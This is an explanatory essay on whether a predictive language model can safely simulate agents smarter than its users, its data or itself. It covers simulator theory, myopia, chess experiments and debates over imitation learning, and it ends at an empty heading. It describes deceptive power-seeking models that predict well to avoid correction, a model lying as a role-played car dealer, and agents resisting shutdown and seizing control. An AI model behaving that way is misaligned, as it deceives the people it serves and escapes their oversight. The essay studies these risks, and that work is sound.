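# Can a predictor stay safe when it simulates agents more capable than itself?

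## Predictors, simulators and the agents they simulate

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. They give it a passage, have it predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the actual text, and adjust the network so that it does slightly better on similar passages. After training on trillions of words, the model can write code, summarise a report or hold a conversation, although nobody taught it those skills separately.

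Predictive models changed an old argument in AI safety, which was about machines that pursue goals. A model that only predicts need not have goals, but people can ask it to predict someone who does. To continue a story about a burglar, it has to work out what the burglar would do. The same is true of a story about a machine far cleverer than any human, whose actions the model has to work out as best it can. Researchers disagree about whether this is safe, and much of the disagreement depends on a few distinctions that are easy to blur.

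### One model, two letters

Language models predict tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a context of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model outputs a probability for every token that could follow. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023).

Training lowers the model's average cross-entropy loss over the training text. For a single prediction, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

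Logarithmic loss is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the true proportions. Suppose that after a certain phrase writers continue with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 for one that assigns 0.5 to each. The loss does not inherently favour "yes" over "no", or true statements over false ones, so a model achieves a low loss on a liar's text by giving high probability to the lies.

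Suppose a language model is given the openings of two letters. One begins, "Dear Mrs Hall, your blood results came back this morning." The other begins, "Dear friend, I write in strict confidence about eleven million dollars." The same network, with the same weights, continues both. In the first letter it gives high probability to a request that Mrs Hall come in on Thursday, and in the second to a request for a small advance fee. It does the same task each time, predicting from the evidence in the text, without switching from a kind mode to a malicious one. To produce a whole letter, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and the resulting sequence is called a rollout.

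Conditioning means fixing some text, usually with a prompt, and sampling what the model expects to accompany it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) also counts fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, when it picks out part of what the original model would have predicted anyway. Conditioning involves inference backwards as well as forwards in time. In the paper's example, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we also learn that the treasure was there yesterday. Similarly, a model uses the opening of a letter as evidence about who wrote it.

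That inference can fail because, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, a user can condition a predictor only on observations, never directly on facts. For example, a user can show the predictor a letter with a clinic's letterhead but can't directly specify that an honest doctor wrote it, and a swindler could print the same letterhead. To get the predictor to simulate the doctor, the user has to supply text that a doctor would produce and a swindler would not, which gets harder as the swindler gets better.

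### The simulator and the simulated

Shanahan and colleagues take their vocabulary from "Simulators", an essay that a writer using the name janus published on the web forum LessWrong in September 2022. In janus's terms, the model together with its sampling loop is a simulator, and the simulated agents, such as the doctor and the swindler, are simulacra. The simulator relates to them roughly as the laws of physics relate to the objects they govern. Those laws govern a murderer's movements, but his aims are not a property of the laws. Likewise, when a student fails an examination, the failure is the student's and not a failure of physics. By the same reasoning, greed is a property of the simulated swindler and not of the network that generates his letter.

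Many simulacra are not agents. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) contrasts a prompt for a description of a forest, which yields sunlight and a stream, with a prompt for a speech on recycling, which yields a speaker trying to persuade an audience.

The comparison with physics is imperfect because a physical system is in some definite state, whereas a page of text leaves most of the writer's state open. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a language model to think of an object, questions it for a while, and then asks it to reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last answer, the model may well name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers, because it had never selected one. The same holds for characters. A letter that opens "I am writing about your account" could come from a bank clerk or a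 thief, and the model's predictions mix the two until later text favours one of them.

This picture leads janus to the prediction orthogonality thesis, that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any goal. The model's own power limits how competent these agents can be, but a strong predictor can still simulate an incompetent one. The thesis extends an older one, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, by adding that agents are in principle predictable. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a hero in a story. Accurate prediction often requires the model to put obstacles in the hero's way, because stories have villains. A model that adopted the hero's goals would predict the story badly.

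Hubinger and colleagues call the thesis basically right, and it is hard to fault as a statement about the training objective. But it assumes that training has produced a predictor, and it explains little about the inside of the network. The output behaves like a simulation, but we can accept that without believing that the network contains a working model of a doctor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, has also argued that predictors are not imitators.

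Shanahan and colleagues add that the simulator is stronger than its characters, because it can produce all of them and they exist only while it runs. It is also weaker in that it has no beliefs or plans, "not even simulated versions", while a character can at least appear to have them. On their view, a user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot has moved the text towards a character who makes threats, rather than revealing a hidden true self.

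### Why a short-sighted predictor looked safe

Before language models worked well, people who thought about advanced AI mostly imagined three kinds of system: agents that pursue a built-in goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. All three can go wrong for a similar reason. Very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, a pattern called instrumental convergence. An agent built to stop global warming has reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't stop the warming once it was off, and it has reason to acquire money and computers. A genie has the same problem until it has completed its order. Even an oracle, if it cared about its long-run record of correct answers, would gain from extra computing power or from a simpler world with easier questions.

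A myopic predictor has no such reason. It makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never uses one prediction to make later ones easier. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, similarly calls an agent time-limited myopic if it gives no weight to reward at any later time. A far-sighted predictor given Mrs Hall's letter could have the doctor repeat one dull sentence forever, because a page of repetition is very easy to predict. The first repetition would be a poor prediction, but the accuracy of the next thousand would more than make up for it. A myopic predictor would not make that poor first prediction, because it gives no weight to the accuracy of later ones.

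Ordinary training gives some reason to expect myopia. The network trains on text that already exists, and its guesses are not added to that text, so they never change what it has to predict next. Training therefore never rewards a guess for its effects on the world. By contrast, an agent that learns by trial and error is rewarded for the consequences of its actions.

This is a good argument, but not a proof. *Open Problems with Myopia*, the forum version of the same essay, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and the first does not guarantee the second. In current networks, training scores each output only on the token being predicted, but it also adjusts the computation at early positions in a passage partly to improve later predictions. Myopia also doesn't prevent plain error. The essay describes a fully myopic imitator that watches a person buy paperclips, wrongly concludes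 that people aim to accumulate them, and starts converting the universe into paperclips.

A larger gap remains even if the predictor is both myopic and accurate. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would do so. A short-sighted predictor of a far-sighted planner outputs far-sighted plans, one token at a time. This is a problem because users often want far-sighted plans. Someone who asks for a predicted ten-year research programme wants the simulated researcher's foresight, and the predictor's myopia does not remove that foresight.

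### More capable than whom?

People who call a simulated agent "more capable" may be making any of three comparisons, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

In the mildest case, the simulated agent is more capable than the people using the predictor. A simulated oncologist knows more about tumours than most patients do, just as a real one does. Those patients cannot check its advice, so they may not notice if the model has inferred from the prompt that it should simulate a confident quack.

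The simulated agent could also be more capable than everyone in the training data. In this case, the simulated doctor would diagnose diseases that no doctor on record has recognised. The model has no examples of such a doctor, so it has to extrapolate from less capable doctors and from whatever it has learned about disease. The past good behaviour of simulated doctors is then weaker evidence about this one, because those doctors were all within the range of the data.

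A simulated agent may also outperform the predictor's own single predictions. Under the prediction orthogonality thesis, the model's power caps the performance of anything it simulates, but that cap is higher over a long rollout. A single prediction allows a fixed amount of computation, while a long rollout allows far more because the model can write down intermediate steps and build on them. Hubinger and colleagues expect such step-by-step reasoning to solve problems that the model could not solve in one pass. A simulated mathematician who works through forty pages may therefore succeed where the network's immediate guess would fail.

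Beyond the cap, the model can still produce its best guess at what a superior mind would do, much as a novelist of ordinary intelligence can write a genius. The imitation will be partly fake, which is reassuring if the worry is that it will match the original, but much less so otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a human doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. This person has only human abilities, but it would still be foolish to trust them. The researchers argue that the same is true of a model of human-level ability that is trying to do this.

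### Two dangers

A model trained to predict could become dangerous if it learns to pursue a different objective, a problem researchers call inner misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues list several things a successful language model might be, including a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Performance in training does not clearly distinguish them, because a deceptive agent would also predict well to avoid being altered by training.

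They nevertheless think that prediction is the easiest version of this problem they know of. In their analysis, deception has an advantage when the intended goal is complicated, because a model might learn a simpler goal first and then pursue the intended one only for show. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that understands the world. "Predict the next token" is nearly trivial by comparison, because almost all the difficulty lies in understanding the world, which any capable model must do anyway. They acknowledge that a predictor also needs some notion of which process it is predicting (what gets written, collected and filtered into its data), and that this notion may not be so simple. Their argument is based on reasoning about what training tends to find, not on measurements of any network.

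The other danger can arise even when training works as intended. The model remains a pure predictor, but someone asks it to continue the text of a dangerous agent, and it does so faithfully. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model prompted to play a crooked car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model must lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. It deceives systematically and tailors its lies to each buyer, though the network has no intention to deceive anyone. In this case, an investigator could expose the deception by posing as each buyer in turn. But Shanahan and colleagues also observe that once such a system can send email or use a bank account, a victim of theft would take little comfort in learning that the system was only playing a role.

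The two dangers call for different remedies, and progress on one can leave the other unchanged. To address hidden goals, researchers would look for better training methods and for tools that reveal what a network computes. Even if they used those tools to confirm that a model was an honest predictor, it would still write the swindler's letter. Better prediction makes this second danger worse, because a more accurate model writes a more convincing letter. Controlling whom the model predicts helps to reduce it.

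Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others, complicates the distinction between simulator and simulacrum. Bereska and Gavves treat it as a second source of dangerous agency, alongside simulated agents, because it can turn the simulator itself into an agent with goals. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models without this training and warn that the distinction may start to break down in models that have it. Companies train their public chatbots this way and give them a stable persona, so the distinction is at best a first approximation for those systems.

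### Humans and arbitrary agents

The harm that a faithful simulation can do depends on the agent being simulated. Humans are the safest candidates. The training data contain so much human writing that the model can predict it with little guesswork. Human abilities also fall within a familiar range, and societies have had centuries to develop safeguards against their misuse, such as audits, second opinions and courts. A simulated human could still be a swindler, but the fraud would be of a familiar kind. Hubinger and colleagues consider human writing, even by rather unusual humans, likely to be fairly safe to predict, but they deny that the same holds for writing by AI systems. Their basic proposal is therefore to have models predict useful human work.

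Little of this applies once the simulated agents are no longer restricted to humans. Under the prediction orthogonality thesis, a simulated agent can have any goal. There are no examples of how a superintelligence behaves, so a model asked to portray one has to draw on fiction, theory and its own extrapolation. The usual defences also assume opponents of roughly human ability.

Many requests fall between these extremes. A user may ask the model to simulate a human researcher who has solved a problem that no human has solved, or a community of researchers working for a thousand years. These requests describe humans but require abilities beyond the human range. If training has succeeded and the model is a myopic predictor with no goals of its own, is it still safe to use when it simulates an agent more capable than its users, anyone in its data, or the model itself?

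## Predicting a chess player stronger than the training games

Chess is a good test of whether a predictor can simulate an agent stronger than anyone in its data, because chess players have ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Ratings are only comparable within one pool of opponents, so a rating of 1500 on Lichess, a free chess server, is not the same strength as a rating of 1500 measured against a chess program. Game records are short texts (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), so a language model can learn to predict them like any other text.

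### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it, so the training task doesn't limit a model to the ability of the best human writer. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" picked two primes and multiplied them, but the predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on ordinary machines. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to manage it either.

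A lot of ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Researchers only had to run their experiment and write down what happened, while a predictor has to anticipate the result. An essay may take days to write, but the network has a fixed number of computational steps for each word. Mistakes are also harder to predict than to make. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone so well that, when she plays him, she makes his slips at the moments he would make them. She can do this without being as error-prone as he is. He concludes that the models' task is harder than being a human, and that a network that becomes good at it probably won't think the way humans do.

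Some commenters accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion that there is no ceiling but objected to his argument for it. One said that a task is only hard or easy relative to a passing mark. Humans also face prediction tasks, such as anticipating what their own eyes will see next, and get by with doing them moderately well. The commenter argued that calling it harder to predict the internet than to be human therefore compares near-perfection at one task with ordinary competence at another. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he only meant that a model that has reached human ability can still lower its loss by getting better, and he endorsed a similar reading. Another critic accepted that the training task is prediction but saw no argument that the trained network is therefore a predictor and not a simulator. In 2024 the same critic added that the question was becoming academic, since developers now also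 train models on synthetic data and with reinforcement learning.

Nothing in the loss function stops a model from improving past the human level, but that doesn't mean training will take it much further. Suppose one token in a million depends on a factorisation, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01. Learning to factor would remove a loss of 4.6 on that token but lower the average loss by less than 0.000005, which is very little pressure to learn a very hard skill. The model's output also may not show all the ability it has, just as an actress playing the part of a weak chess player will make weak moves however well she understands him.

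### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky has an older argument about the reverse case, in which the agent is cleverer than its predictor. If you could predict every move of a chess champion, you could play as well as the champion by making the moves you predicted. So a weaker player can't predict every move, but can still be nearly certain that the champion will win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of depicting characters cleverer than their author.

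The argument concerns exact prediction. A model that only gives probabilities can correctly predict a champion's next move more than half the time without playing nearly as well. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess model on about a billion Lichess games, trained it further on games involving strong players, and then fine-tuned a copy on 17,561 games by Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. In games held back from training, the copy's first choice matched Carlsen's move 56.9% of the time. Its rating was 1903, against 1890 before the fine-tuning, a difference within the measurement error. These ratings come from matches with a deliberately weakened version of Stockfish, a powerful chess program, so they can't be compared with Carlsen's official 2823. But the copy scored only 21% against Maia-3, another model that predicts human moves.

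The model had matched 55.4% of Carlsen's moves before this fine-tuning. Apparently a decent player would also choose most of a champion's moves. The champion's advantage must come from the rest, where one bad substitute can lose the game. If matches were independent, a model that matches 56.9% of moves would match forty in a row about once in six billion attempts. But the experiment doesn't show that a predictor could never play as well as Carlsen. Badanin says that his player fine-tunes mostly failed, and he blames the small number of games that any one person has played online.

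### Estimating how good the players are

Weak and strong players make different moves, so a predictor of chess games can do better if it estimates the players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such an estimate inside a network. He trained two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million Lichess games. Their only input was the text of the games, one character at a time, with no board or rules. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which he puts at roughly 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had left the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not just repeating memorized games.

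Karvonen then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. One set identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. Another probe classified the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time, although the network had never received a rating. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time. So some information about the player's rating is easy to recover even from an untrained network, but training added a good deal.

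To test whether the network uses this estimate, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played. Subtracting that difference instead should make it play worse. He tried this on ordinary games and on games that began with 20 random moves. These were Karvonen's results for the larger model against Stockfish's lowest level:

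| Starting position | No change | Towards strong players | Towards weak players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row shows, on a small scale, the kind of inference a model makes from the opening of a letter. Twenty random moves look like terrible play, and Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of games that began this way as low-skill. The network therefore predicts more terrible moves, even though it can play better. Shifting its activations towards those associated with strong play recovers much of the lost strength.

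On an ordinary board (the first row), the same steering added less than three percentage points. Karvonen suggests the gain was small because the average rating in his data was 1690, already above what the network could manage, which left little room for improvement. Steering can bring out ability the network isn't using, but if his explanation is right, it can't add ability the network lacks. The prediction orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect this limit.

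A request also works only if the training data gives the model some basis for interpreting its wording. Badanin's main model takes instructions in plain English, such as "trade queens as early as possible", and often follows them. But asking it for strong or weak play doesn't change how well it plays, because every player described in its instruction data had a rating of at least 2200, so it had no examples from which to learn the difference.

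### How a model can outplay everyone it learned from

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a predictor can beat all the players in its data. The researchers trained separate 50-million-weight models on Lichess games from January to October 2023, played by people rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw moves and results but no ratings. To rate each model on the same scale as the human players, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, at three levels whose Lichess ratings they had already measured. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

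The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how the software chooses moves. At temperature 1, the software draws moves in proportion to the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest move. No model played above its ceiling at temperature 1. At 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. That put the 1000 model 450 to 500 points above the best players it had learned from, enough to score about 94% against them. The model with the 1500 ceiling did not exceed it at either temperature.

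Such a model can beat the players it learned from by always choosing the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose a position has four plausible moves, and each player finds the best one 40% of the time and plays each of the other three 20% of the time. An accurate predictor learns these proportions. If it draws moves at random from them, it also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always takes the most likely move, it finds the best move every time.

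Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a player plays the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks a move at random, with ρ below 1, a model that learns to predict the player will outplay them at a low enough temperature. In the example above, ρ is 0.8, because a random pick is also the best of the four moves a quarter of the time, and 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4. They also prove that sampling at temperature 1 can never beat the best player when all the players contribute equally to every kind of position, because the model's expected result is then the average of the players' results.

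This assumes that the players' errors are spread across different wrong moves. Suppose instead that one wrong move is so tempting that players choose it 45% of the time, the best move 40%, and the other two 7.5% each. A predictor that picks the most likely move will then make that mistake every time and do worse than any of the players. The move frequencies don't show that the most popular move is a mistake.

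The details of the experiment fit the averaging explanation. For the model with the 1000 ceiling, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that Stockfish considered best from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by over five in some positions. We'd expect this if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders that most of their peers would have avoided. The researchers suspect that the failed model's training data were too uniform. In positions that came up often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the rating ceiling rose. The researchers say, more or less, that a 1000 player is a noisy 1500 player but a 1500 player isn't a noisy 2000 player, because the stronger players' remaining mistakes are ones they share. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only three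 models, and the variety of moves could only be measured in common positions, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. If no player in the data would ever consider a brilliant sacrifice, an accurate predictor gives it almost no probability, and lowering the temperature makes it even less likely. The model becomes stronger than the players it learned from by choosing moves that they often made themselves, so this is about the least dangerous kind of superhuman ability.

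### Combining skills and thinking for longer

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes averaging from two other ways a model can beat its sources. To separate them, the researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, made up experts who each knew some facts about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts made independent errors and each got only 20% of the facts right, averaging let the model get more than 80% right, because the wrong answers were scattered so widely that the right one was usually the most common.

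The same researchers point out that people often share misconceptions, in which case a model needs some way to give more weight to those who know better. This happens automatically if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose nine club players misjudge a certain endgame in the same way and a tenth, a specialist, understands it. If all ten contribute equally many examples, the mistaken examples outnumber the correct ones nine to one. If the specialist contributes twenty times as many examples as each of the others, the correct examples outnumber the mistaken ones twenty to nine. In the fictional world, models were almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they stuck closely to their own subjects.

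Some questions need knowledge that no single expert has. One person might know where a singer was born and another might know who is mayor of that town, while neither could name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues found that such questions were much harder for their model. It could recall nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for crude guessing from word statistics. When it was allowed to write down the intermediate step (the town, in this example), its accuracy rose above 60%. Writing the step down splits a question that no expert could answer into two that some expert could. The model learns nothing new by doing this, but it does more computation before answering.

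Chess programs gain strength from search, which means trying out moves, replies, and replies to those replies, then judging the positions they reach. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, a model that learned only from human games, including how long people thought over their moves. With a search that runs longer in positions where a human would think longer, Allie played at grandmaster strength against opponents rated around 2500. This shows that a simulated player can be stronger than the predictor's immediate guesses, though grandmaster strength is still within human ability. Badanin measured the effect of search in ChessLFM, a model that had learned from Stockfish. A shallow search raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 and made each move take about thirty times as long.

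Search can also produce better data. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, starts with a network that has random weights. A search guided by this network plays games against itself, and the network trains to predict the search's moves and the results of the games. The improved network then guides a better search, which plays better games, and the process repeats. In each round, the network learns to predict a stronger player, which is the same network with search added. AlphaZero became far stronger than the best human players this way, without training on any human games.

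*Chessformer* (2026) trained new networks to predict a fixed collection of games that Leela had played against itself after its strength levelled off. The type of network used in the searches that produced the games made almost no difference. *Chessformer* takes this to mean that the strength of the player being predicted matters far more than the type of network it uses. If so, a predictor can go well past human ability when its data contain a superhuman player, but the difficulty is getting the first such player.

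Leela's training signal comes from the rules of chess. When the network overrates an attack, the search built on it loses games, and the next round of training corrects the mistake. A model trained only on human games has no such correction and must work out how someone better than all of those humans would play. This is extrapolation in the strict sense, and none of these experiments shows a model doing it. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

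The distinction also matters for safety. If a model becomes superhuman by averaging or by choosing the right expert, people can find each of its answers in the data and compare it with what humans say. A system that uses search and self-play may settle on moves that no human would have considered, and there may be no human answers to compare them with.

### How far can a model extrapolate?

Dearnaley (2023), in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, argues that strict extrapolation stops working fairly quickly. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon far surpasses humans.) He imagines a language model large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1000, if such a number means anything. Trained on internet text, the model would never do this unprompted, because nobody that intelligent wrote any of it. It would imitate someone with an IQ of 100 very accurately. Developers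 could push it towards cleverer characters, but it would have little text from very clever people to go on. Dearnaley guesses that it could reach an IQ of 180, maybe 200, perhaps 220.

Dearnaley's reason is that some consequences of intelligence are much easier to guess than others. We can easily imagine that a cleverer person would work faster, know more words, and reliably solve problems that the rest of us solve only now and then. It is harder to imagine how they would solve a problem that nobody has ever solved, and harder still to say how several such new abilities would work together, or what such people would achieve after growing up among equally clever teachers and friends. Dearnaley thinks these harder-to-guess effects are the important ones. He mentions that geniuses in films tend to make a very predictable set of mistakes because their writers are not geniuses.

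So to get further, he says, developers would have to simulate a great many people with an IQ of, say, 240, have them write at least a new internet's worth of text, and train the next model on it. He assumes that such people would take 2.4 times as much computation to simulate and that the new model would need 2.4 times as much text. Producing that text would then take 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8, times as much computation as simulating the original internet, which developers got almost for free. Each later step would take still more computation, and this estimate leaves out the physical experiments that someone would have to carry out for the simulated scientists.

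I wouldn't put much weight on the numbers, and neither does Dearnaley, who admits he picked one of his exponents because it gives an interesting result. IQ ranks people relative to one another, so someone with an IQ of 240 isn't 2.4 times as clever as someone with an IQ of 100 in any clear sense. But the numbers only affect the estimate of how fast progress would be, not the claim that unseen abilities are hard to predict. That claim is close to Vingean uncertainty, since a model that could predict exactly what the genius would write would already have the genius's ability.

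Dearnaley later added a large exception. In mathematics, simulated environments and perhaps programming, a computer can check answers quickly and with little computation, so a model can generate its own training data and keep only what works. He thinks this could take models far beyond humans in those fields, and we might have mathematicians with an IQ of 1000 long before we have equally capable scientists. Chess also fits this exception, and Leela is an example.

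People who expect prediction itself to scale to superintelligence would say that Dearnaley pays too much attention to the writers and too little to what they write about. Yudkowsky quotes a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produce it. What a medical case report says, for example, depends on how the tumour behaved as well as on the doctor who wrote it. A model that kept improving at predicting those reports might come to understand tumours better than any doctor does, and a simulated doctor could then use that understanding to make a diagnosis that no real one has made. On this view, the model can learn more about the world than the writers knew and reason from there, without having to extrapolate from clever people to cleverer ones.

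Karvonen's networks provide some evidence for each side. They learned to track the pieces from text that never showed a board, which is the kind of hidden process Sutskever had in mind. They still played worse than the average player in their data. But the networks were tiny, and knowing where the pieces are is far from knowing what to do with them, so I don't think we can infer much from these results about how well a large model could play.

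The deciding factor seems to be whether anything corrects the model once it has gone past its data. In chess, losing games exposes bad ideas. A model that predicts the work of a superhuman biologist or strategist gets no such correction unless someone runs the experiment or tries the plan, and the people reading its answer may be unable to tell a real insight from a convincing imitation. This lack of correction limits what the model can do, but it is not much of a safety guarantee, because acting on even a poor guess at what a hostile superintelligence would write could be dangerous.

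## Imitating a human being

An ordinary person seems like the safest agent for a predictor to simulate. An imitation learner is a predictor trained on the actions of a demonstrator, usually a human. In each situation, it predicts what the demonstrator would do, draws one action from that prediction, and takes it. If the demonstrator is a doctor, the learner might read test results and send each patient the kind of letter the doctor would have sent.

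Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced learner trained to imitate humans would probably not drive humanity extinct. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. A learner that took control and then let everyone die would be a poor imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. But an advanced learner should imitate well, because its training rewards nothing else. Cohen and Hutter therefore think anyone who expects a catastrophe owes a complete explanation of how training that pushes so strongly towards harmless behaviour could produce such harmful behaviour.

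Cohen and Hutter's claim covers only extinction and only pure imitation. A learner that imitates a swindler and robs people is therefore not a counterexample. They think AI systems trained to plan over long periods are an extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat those systems differently from pure imitators. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn that a system may stop behaving like the original predictor once developers add reinforcement learning.

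When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett commented that he accepted its conclusion but not its reasoning. He said that no human has ruled the world because no human has been able to, so we can't learn from history what a person would do with that ability. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before that point, and that someone who received $10 million, for example, would not take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Barnett thought that plenty of people would take the $10 trillion without asking permission, and he would be surprised if fewer than 10% did.

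Barnett seems right that the absence of world rulers is evidence about human abilities, not human motives. His objection does less to weaken the claim that very few people would accept extinction. He is "pretty confident" of that claim, though he calls this weak evidence about a situation nobody has been in. He would rather say that imitators are safe because they won't have godlike powers, but he doesn't think weakness is a sound basis for safety in the long run. For a single learner that works at human speed, the two explanations are nearly equivalent, because a learner that acted with godlike ability would no longer be imitating anyone.

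### A planner inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments against their view. One concerns stories about superintelligences, and another concerns hidden civilisations that might be supplying the learner's data. In the other four, a learner studies humans and some part of it ends up pursuing its own goals.

One argument comes from a short post Yudkowsky wrote in January 2023. To predict how a doctor will treat a patient who can't swallow tablets, a learner has to work out how else to get the drug into the patient. This is planning, so a learner that predicts planners well must contain something that can plan. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, this inner planner will probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will then do so.

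They reply that this treats two kinds of planning as one. Human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy. The doctor thinks of a few options and picks one that should work. A planner that ends up ruling the world has to be far more thorough and treat everything within reach as a resource for its goal. A learner needs to simulate human planning to predict humans, but nobody has explained why simulating the thorough kind would help it predict anything that happens on Earth.

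Cohen and Hutter also see a more basic mistake. A planner needs as input a goal, a set of available actions, and some account of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money in a bank account. The planner then outputs a list of keystrokes. No computers get built unless someone or something enters those keystrokes, and nothing in the argument suggests that any part of the learner would.

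They consider one exception. The planner's output is a set of values in a computer's memory, so if its available actions were to write values into those same memory locations, computing the plan would also carry it out. But such a plan would not help a learner predict a doctor, because doctors don't act by writing values into the learner's memory. Training would therefore not lead the learner to run its planner on such inputs.

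The reply succeeds against the argument as stated. That a learner contains a planner doesn't imply that the planner has a goal of its own or any means of pursuing one. But simulated plans can still affect the world. Nobody sends the emails in the example, but people build imitation learners to act. Once software sends whatever emails the learner predicts, the plan is carried out, and safety then depends on the other half of the reply, that the plan is one a human would make.

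### Is a simulated agent an agent?

In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a 2023 dialogue by Zack Davis, the pessimist Doomimir dismisses a conversation in which the language model GPT-4 plays an assistant that accepts correction. He calls it role-play and says the model would claim to be a cat or a rock just as easily if instructed to. The other character, Simplicia, agrees that it is role-play, "but a simulation of an agent is an agent". She mentions SayCan, a system in which a language model turns the request "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot to carry out, such as finding a sponge and bringing it to the user. Similarly, when GPT-4's assistant character agrees to shut down, a programmer could connect its answer to a command that really shuts the system down.

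Simplicia seems to disagree with Cohen and Hutter because they are talking about different stages, planning a treatment and carrying it out. A correct prediction of the doctor's treatment plan is itself a treatment plan, and it works as well as if the doctor had written it, just as a simulated addition gives a real sum. Carrying out the plan is more like a storm, which doesn't get anyone wet when it is simulated. Nothing happens to the patient until someone puts the prediction into effect, and then the patient gets the same treatment whether or not we call the simulated doctor a real agent.

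If so, an imitation is about as safe as the person it imitates would be with the same access. Simplicia takes this as good news. She thinks language models do useful work by following patterns in how people reason, so their competence and common sense have the same source. When they stop resembling people, for instance by repeating one phrase endlessly, they usually become useless rather than cunning. She has also had GPT-4 play various characters. One of them, an obsessive pizza chef, minds if she turns off his oven for a week, but when she orders the model to obey, it does.

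Doomimir thinks none of this is much evidence about a system cleverer than people. It is hard to settle that through conversations with a model, because its answers in familiar situations fit many different accounts of what it would do in unfamiliar ones.

### Perfect planners are simpler to describe

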